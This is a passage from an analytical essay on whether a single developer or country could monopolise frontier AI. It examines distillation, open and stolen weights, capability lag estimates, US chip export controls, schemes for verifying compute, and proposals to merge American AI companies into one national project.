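A student model may not learn everything its teacher can do. K3 came close to the best American models on many public tests in July 2026, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did much worse at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The Decoder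 suggests that distillation may explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against such requests, which would leave a follower with few answers to copy.

The agencies recommend that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Blocking by individual companies has had limited success. After OpenAI and Anthropic blocked Moonshot, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Blocking would be more effective for a monopolist, because a blocked follower would have no comparable model to switch to. But the monopolist would still have to sell access to somebody, and the more customers it had, the harder it would be to check them.

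### Released and stolen weights

When a developer releases a model's weights, followers get the finished model the same day and can build their own models from it. Only the developer or its government can prevent a release, and many Chinese developers could release weights. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese developers strong enough to affect the industry's economics, compared with three American leaders.

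Many customers don't need the best model, and open-weight models can be far cheaper. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, DeepSeek's model completed less of the attack.

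On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

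Those recommendations would leave most private companies free to use Chinese models. A monopoly on the most advanced AI would therefore have to compete with free models a few months older, or persuade the government to ban them over the objections of American businesses that rely on them. US export controls on American models can't prevent this competition, because they don't affect the supply of Chinese models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does.

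Theft is the fastest way to catch up with a model that its owner won't release. The weights of a model as large as K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. A thief pays nothing for training and has no lag, however large the leader's budget. Developers can slow theft by giving very few people access to the weights and limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold them. There is little public evidence on how often theft happens, because successful thieves have no reason to announce it. A stolen model soon becomes outdated, since the weights don't show how to build the next one. The thief also needs enough chips to run the model.

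### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the capability lag retrospectively. They take a follower's best model, find when a leading developer first had an equally good one, and count the months between the two.

To compare models across many tests, CAISI and Epoch AI use item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. In CAISI's version, each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is:

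p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so if DeepSeek's model has a 30% chance of solving one, GPT-5.5 has about an 84% chance.

UK AISI uses only cybersecurity tasks. For Kimi K3, scaling01 made two preliminary calculations, one using Epoch AI's index and one using the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company.

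| Measured by | Followers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
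| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro two months behind, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI's figure is probably closer to the truth, because it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) describes how one Kimi model fell from fourth in the world to well down the ranking after Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more private tests to its index in October 2026. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is now twelfth with 47 points, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

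Some widely quoted figures compare leaderboard scores rather than time. The Next Web, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7% by early 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. A 3% difference could correspond to a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how hard the questions are.

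Unreleased models complicate every method in the table. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, from 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes. Anthropic announced the model in April for selected organisations only, and released the similarly capable Fable 5 to the public in June. A lag measured from the public release therefore starts three and a half months late. Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, which might add a month to the true lag.

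A backward-looking lag also measures how long others took to reach a level that the leader passed some time ago. A would-be monopolist needs to know how long others will take to reach its current level, which nobody can measure until they get there. By extending past trends, scaling01 expects Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Extending Moonshot's own, steeper trend gives 8.6 months. Both are well above K3's backward-looking lag of about five months.

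The lag seemed to be shrinking until the middle of 2026. UK AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind in cybersecurity through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in July 2026. The trend may have reversed by November. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. Constantin reports that Z.ai's next large model is late. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

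Even nine months would be within the range that Epoch AI has recorded since 2023, and it would not keep competitors out for long.

### Whether a lead could become permanent

All of these figures cover a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over improving AI, the company with the best system may improve it fastest, and a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can catch up.

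A lasting lead could be well under way before the usual measurements showed it. Suppose one unit is a month of progress at the pace of 2025, and a follower starts seven units behind. The leader then triples its pace and the follower doesn't. After a year the leader has gained 36 units and the follower 12, so the gap has grown from 7 to 31. At its own pace, the follower would need 31 months to reach the leader's current level. But a backward-looking measurement, which counts how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, would give a lag of only about ten months, because the leader passed that level early in the year.

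Some evidence suggests that AI research has begun to speed up. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from this record that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. METR notes in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. OpenAI also suggested that AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

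None of these figures measures how much AI research speeds up further AI research. Anthropic's estimate relies on ratings from its own models, and OpenAI's record measures only how well its models predict the company's own code. But METR's calculation is hard to dismiss, because a sevenfold change is much larger than the usual variation between one model and the next. 祁 thinks that AI-driven research may already be helping American developers pull away from Chinese ones. The timing is consistent with this, but chip controls, the distillation crackdown and the new version of the Artificial Analysis index could also explain much of the apparent change.

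A leader could protect its advantage further by keeping its best model to itself. Competitors would have no answers to copy and might not even know what the model could do, while the leader used it for research. But AI developers depend on sales and on investors who expect sales. As a compromise, Anthropic sells Fable to the public and gives only selected organisations access to the more powerful Mythos, so most outsiders can distil only the weaker model.

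The main objection to the lasting-lead argument is that several companies are speeding up together. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both score 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points behind Fable 5.2. If the follower in the calculation above also triples its pace, the gap stays at seven units but the follower needs only 2.3 months to cover that distance, so faster research would shorten the lag in calendar time. Followers also have AI systems that can do research. For example, K3, which anyone can download, matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips, according to scaling01.

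On present evidence, faster research looks more likely to separate the three American leaders from everyone else than to leave one company alone in the lead. Much depends on what limits automated research. If the limit is good ideas, they will leak to competitors through the same channels as before. If it is the computing power needed to run thousands of AI researchers and test their ideas, Chinese developers are at a serious disadvantage, because China has only about a twentieth of the world's AI compute.

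## Whether control of chips could keep competitors out

China is short of computing power partly because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2022. A would-be monopolist with government backing could try to do the same to all its competitors.

Chips are easier to control than anything else a developer needs, because only a few factories can make the best ones. They become outdated within several years, so a competitor needs a steady supply rather than one secret shipment. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips also draws roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and is hard to hide from satellites.

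### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip begins as a file that specifies the positions of billions of transistors. A factory uses a lithography machine to print this design on a silicon wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. The factory cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, and another plant mounts them next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Cloud companies then connect thousands of finished chips in a data centre.

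| Step | Leading companies | Home country | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | SMEE, without EUV |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD | United States | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | United States | Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance |

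China has companies at every step of chipmaking but lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chipmaker SMIC uses older lithography machines and exposes each layer several times, which costs more and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese laboratory had built an EUV prototype, but it had not yet produced a working chip. No Chinese company makes HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing 2026). *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Huawei asked prospective buyers of its Ascend 960DT chip to supply their own HBM.

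No country has the whole chip supply chain. ASML's machines contain German mirrors and a light source from San Diego, while TSMC depends on American etching machines and Japanese chemicals. The United States uses its share of the chain to control the rest through its foreign direct product rule, under which a company anywhere may need American permission to sell a chip made with American technology. The US government can therefore stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer.

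### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, restricted sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's A100 and of the machines for making them. The rule covered a chip only if it both computed fast enough and had fast enough connections to other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. BIS closed that loophole a year later. It also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries on a list of restricted companies, so that factories needed a licence to supply them (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*). In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment.

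These rules mainly targeted China, but the Biden administration's last one, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have covered the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced a cap, which they could raise by meeting security standards or making an agreement with the US government. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy no advanced chips. Companies from the top tier that wanted to exceed the caps abroad had to keep 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the largest closed models.

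The Diffusion Rule is the closest any government has come to rationing the world's AI compute, and it lasted four months. Seven Republican senators argued in April 2025 that it would drive customers to cheap Chinese substitutes. Its defenders thought strict controls were necessary to preserve the American lead. In May 2025 the Trump administration called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and announced that it would not enforce it and would write a simpler one. A monopoly that relied on chip controls would need successive governments to keep them in place.

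American policy then loosened for a while. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and charged a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

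Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached China at first. A US official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The Chinese government was now the main obstacle, because it wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. When the first deliveries came in August, the US allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

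The United States tightened its policy again on 19 November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centres. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) describes guidance from May that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed licences to obtain such chips, but the guidance did not settle what they could rent from others. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Centres already doing so have 90 days to get a licence.

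The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company, and threatens sanctions against countries that tolerate evasion. It also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The Commerce Department skipped the usual advance consultation, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

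Congress may go further. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a set of stricter chip bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The text of the annual defence bill, published five days later, would further restrict China's access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). A statute would be harder to reverse than the department's rules, which have changed direction twice in less than two years.

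### What the controls have done to China's supply

The controls are not the only reason China's share of the world's AI compute is small and falling, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres. But Chinese companies would surely have bought more of the best chips if they could have.

Chinese production has not filled the gap. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each 910C performs roughly four-fifths as many operations per second as an H100, so all 600,000 would equal about 480,000 H100s, fewer than xAI alone used in December 2025. CNews (2026) reported in *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* that Chinese chipmakers raised their prices by up to 50% within two months, partly because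 imported memory was expensive.

Estimates of smuggling are very uncertain. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and says that some of those chips may have gone to China. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 to 400,000 chips, which is the most that could have reached China through those deals. There was also a large leak earlier in the supply chain. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through other companies.

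The largest publicly reported stock consists of legal chips. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so this stock would match all the computing power xAI had at the end of 2025. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts, which would come to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of the normal price. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia recorded most of the sales elsewhere. Even if only a tenth of the chips are there, China could add noticeably to its compute by changing its own import policy.

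### Who could be kept out

Export controls do not restrict the competitors closest to the frontier, which are American. The three leading companies already have plenty of chips, and Google designs its own. To create a monopoly, the US government would have to take compute away from two of them or force all three to merge.

Allied countries are hard to exclude because the chip supply chain depends on them. The Netherlands and Japan joined the controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, at some cost to their own companies, because they shared at least part of the American concern about China. But an American monopoly would require the Dutch to withhold machines from any factory that supplied European AI developers, and South Korea to do the same with its memory chips. They could refuse and threaten to cut off the American project instead. Even the Diffusion Rule put the Netherlands, Japan, South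 Korea and Taiwan in its top tier, where they could buy chips almost freely.

An international monopoly that included these countries would have much more control over chips, because its members would hold every critical step outside China. Its main remaining problem would be China's own production, which the controls encourage. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes how the two companies have gained from Nvidia's retreat, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts expect an almost complete shift to domestic chips. However, domestic companies could supply 90% of a market that is short of chips and still leave China far behind. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, but the controls accelerated that policy by giving Huawei and Cambricon customers who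 would otherwise have bought Nvidia's better products, and whose purchases now fund the two companies' next generation of chips.

### How tight a limit would have to be

How many chips does a competitor need? The time it takes to train a model is approximately:

time = C / (N × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4)

C is the number of operations in the training run and N is the number of H100s. Each H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴ operations) and GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵).

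| Number of chips | Where the number comes from | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 760 | Limit on remote access in the November 2026 rule | 7 months | 7 years |
| 50,000 | Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a middle-tier country, through 2027 | 3 days | 39 days |
| 600,000 | H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 7 hours | 3 days |

The first row converts a legal threshold into a number of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. It applies to a single data centre or several linked ones.

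Real projects would take longer than these times, which leave out experiments and are calculated as if hundreds of thousands of chips worked together as efficiently as a few thousand. The times still show how strict a cap would have to be. The Diffusion Rule would have let a middle-tier country repeat GPT-5's training run in less than six weeks. The remote-access limit is about 66 times stricter, but a company willing to wait could still train Kimi K2.5 under it.

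A fixed cap also weakens as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, regulators would have to reduce the cap from 760 chips to 95 within two years to keep the same models out of reach. A competitor with a twentieth of the compute it needs would have enough in less than three years, without buying more chips.

Chip limits are weaker still against people who only want to run a model. Kimi K3's weights are already public and take up 2.8 terabytes, so 20 H200s, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, can hold them. Running the model also takes some spare memory, but a few dozen chips are enough. No export control could reliably keep that many chips away from a determined group.

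### Why total compute still matters

Supporters of chip controls can reply that a monopolist only needs to stay ahead, even if others can repeat its old training runs. Staying ahead depends more on total compute than on the size of one run. A company with 20 times as many chips can test far more ideas and serve more customers, whose payments fund the next data centre. Running one copy of a model takes a few dozen chips, so running a hundred thousand copies takes millions.

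The last advantage grows if AI systems do the research themselves, because chips then replace scientists. Suppose research speed rises with compute raised to some power α. A leader with R times as much compute moves faster by a factor of:

Rᵅ

If R is 20, the leader advances about 4.5 times as fast when α is 0.5, but only 1.8 times as fast when α is 0.2. Nobody has a reliable estimate of α for frontier research, and much of the disagreement about chip controls is about its value. Moonshot fears that its releases would be much slower without its overseas computing power, which suggests that compute matters a good deal. The November rule would take that computing power away if BIS enforced it and refused licences.

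So the reply gives reason to think that China could be kept out, but much less reason to think that a monopoly would be stable, because several companies own the compute on the American side.

### Checking a limit on compute

A government that limits other countries' compute has to know how many chips they have and what the chips are doing. Counting the chips is easier than learning their use, because a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. Inspectors could count new chips at those factories and track them to their buyers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres.

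No such registry exists, so American officials rely on export licences, occasional visits and the sellers' own checks on their customers. The November rule makes those checks stricter and requires data centres to find out whether a Chinese company owns or controls a customer. Satellites can help find unregistered sites, but only large ones. The 760 chips in the table would use about one megawatt, too little for their site to stand out in satellite images.

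A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to tell whether exported chips have gone somewhere they shouldn't. The options include inspections, statements from the companies and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose among them and have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the bill's reference to "periodic" inspections, because owners who know when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Nuclear agreements allow inspections at short notice for that reason.

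Location signals rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. If the round trip takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the chip is no further away than:

d = c × t / 2

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres, which rules out mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without stealing the key. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

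A location signal doesn't show who is using the chip or for what. A chip in Malaysia may be where its export licence says and still be training a model for a company in Beijing. Aarne and Petrie's main proposal would address this with a second processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that could report on the chip's work or block prohibited jobs. Parts of the system exist, including commercial security processors and tamper-resistant cases, but the complete system is only a design. Aarne and Petrie doubt that ordinary commercial security would withstand an attack by a government.

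They would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone has tampered with n devices and inspectors sample a fraction p, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Devices tampered with | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would therefore expose most attempts to build a secret training cluster, because such a cluster needs thousands of chips. It would almost never catch someone who tampers with a single chip, and Aarne and Petrie warn that one tampered chip may be enough to steal a powerful model's weights. Other measures, such as guards and cameras at the factory, would have to protect against that. Detection also has to be fast enough to deter a government from cheating.

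The countries involved would also have to trust the sealed processor, since whoever controls it might be able to switch off other people's chips. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected back doors in a much simpler chip, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two security processors, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. This would make it hard for either side to cheat, but it would also remove the unilateral control that a national monopolist would want.

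Chips already in use have no such processor. The five largest American developers alone used the equivalent of about six million H100s at the end of 2025. If the world's AI compute triples every year, a standard applied to all new chips could cover eight-ninths of it within two years. But the older chips would still work, and six million H100s are 120 times the cap that the Diffusion Rule set for a whole country.

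## Whether one country could combine its companies into a single project

Several companies own the American compute, so an American monopoly would require the government to combine them or close all but one. The best-known proposal for a national project came in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted leading AI, cloud and data centre companies to get multiyear contracts and the project to get a DX rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others, so the project could have taken chips ahead of every private customer.

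Despite its name, this programme would have paid companies to work for the government without merging them. Axios (2025) reported that the commission was still promoting it in February 2025. That month the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his executive order also compared to the Manhattan Project. The mission connects government supercomputers and scientific data with AI for research, with private developers as partners. No federal programme has merged the leading developers or taken one over.

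In 2026 the debate moved from funding to ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in stock. A seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions, according to the Office of Senator Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gives the bill's threshold as $200 million in sales. In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading company give the government a 5% stake, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026).

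A 5% stake would bring the government money but little control, whereas half the votes in every leading company would let one commission stop them all from racing each other. The companies would still exist separately, but they would no longer be independent competitors.

### What the government could use

**Contracts** are the mildest means. Bostrom points out that the US government has much control over defence companies without owning them, partly because it is their main customer. Lockheed Martin, for example, makes about three-quarters of its sales to the US government. AI developers depend on the government far less. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four of them contracts worth up to $200 million each, slightly more than Anthropic now earns in a day.

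Even a dominant customer may not want a monopoly supplier. After the Cold War the Pentagon encouraged defence companies to merge, and the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 to 5. But in 1998 the government opposed Lockheed's plan to buy Northrop Grumman, because it didn't want to depend on so few suppliers.

**Buying the companies** would be expensive. If a half stake in the biggest AI companies is worth $7 trillion, as the name of Sanders' fund implies, the companies are worth about $14 trillion, or roughly two years of federal spending. The government could instead buy just the AI developers, but it would then have to separate Google DeepMind from the rest of Google. Shareholders who knew that the project needed their company could also hold out for a higher price.

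**Emergency powers** are quicker. Bostrom notes that the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies disclose their capabilities and put government orders first. The Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement, so developers could pool some research without merging. It does not let the president take ownership of the companies. President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress.

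Congress can authorize the president to take control of a whole industry, as it did with the railways. President Wilson took them over in December 1917 under a wartime law. The government ran the competing lines as a single system, paid their owners rent, and gave them back in March 1920. This is probably the closest American precedent for combining an industry's companies by force. But unlike railways, AI companies get much of their value from researchers, who can resign.

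**Nationalisation** would make the change permanent. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so Congress would have to spend about as much as it would to buy the companies. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize them for next to nothing, which the courts would almost certainly reject. Sanders' tax avoids this expense by collecting shares. The companies would probably argue that the tax amounts to a seizure without payment, and the case could take years.

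Foreign investors own part of the companies the government would be taking. SoftBank of Japan is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and state funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. A US government committee, CFIUS, can block foreign investors from gaining control of a company or limit their access to information, but this doesn't remove their right to compensation. Singapore's trade agreement with the United States lets Singaporean investors take an expropriation claim to an international tribunal. A seizure would also deter the foreign investors who help pay for data centres.

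Foreign staff are a bigger practical problem. Full American security clearances normally require citizenship, and under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as exporting it to the employee's country. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Many of the foreign researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents, but a project that applied ordinary clearance rules would still lose a significant part of its staff, and other countries' developers would be eager to hire them.

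### One Western project or several

In Forethought's 2024 comparison of one Western project with several, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson mostly equate "Western" with American. They expect a merger to reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could also slow the companies down, and teams within one project might still compete. Competition has some safety benefits too, because it gives companies a reason to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

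The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Speeding up now might give the United States a long enough lead to slow down later, but the larger lead might also alarm China.

A simple model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, helps to separate these effects. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI turns out safe. Safety takes time, so a team's score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The leader's advantage in skill is Δ. The hostility between the teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for its rival to win safely as to do so itself, to 1, where it considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

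If the leader chooses s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of a good outcome. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), so the safest level the leader can choose without losing is:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

A merger lets the leader choose a higher safety level only if it increases the lead (Δ) by a larger proportion than it increases hostility (e). With Δ at 0.2 and e at 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5. If a merger raises Δ to 0.3 and e stays the same, the safety level rises to 0.75. If the merger also raises e to 0.9, because China now faces a government project meant to beat it, the safety level falls to 0.33.

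Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond by centralising too, and perhaps by trying to slow the American project, for example with a blockade of Taiwan. They also think a government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

The American lead might not grow much anyway. At the end of 2025, the three leading American developers together used the equivalent of about 4.5 million H100s, 2.6 times as many as OpenAI alone. Suppose the largest Chinese developer has a quarter of China's AI compute, so a Chinese merger would give it four times as much. Suppose also that both countries now advance at the same pace, and that research speed rises with compute to the power α, as in the earlier calculation about chips. The table starts with an American lead of seven months and shows the lead a year later, in months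 of progress at today's pace.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges its developers | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Only the United States does | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| Both do | 2.3 | 5.7 |

On these assumptions the United States would be worse off if both countries merged their developers, because Chinese compute is more scattered, so China would gain more from pooling it. The calculation leaves out the drawbacks of merging, which could be large. Hadshar and Davidson expect more bureaucracy and less innovation. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that officials would have to decide which technical solutions to develop. A wrong decision would be especially harmful in a single project, since no competitor would be trying the alternative.

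#### Theft

A single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them, and the help of the government's own security experts. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 27% (1 − 0.9³). A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below that. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would be much safer against China, which would try harder, and perhaps earlier, to steal the weights if only one project had them. They think centralisation is more likely to stop weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, and they see no reason why the government couldn't secure several companies.

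Readers of the note made two good objections to this. One is that an attacker can choose the company with the worst security, so protecting several companies means bringing all of them up to the same high standard. The other is that the comparison should hold capability constant. A merged project would attract more serious attacks because its AI was more powerful, but separate companies would attract the same attacks once they built equally powerful AI. Because they would build it later, they would at least have more time to improve their security.

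#### Power

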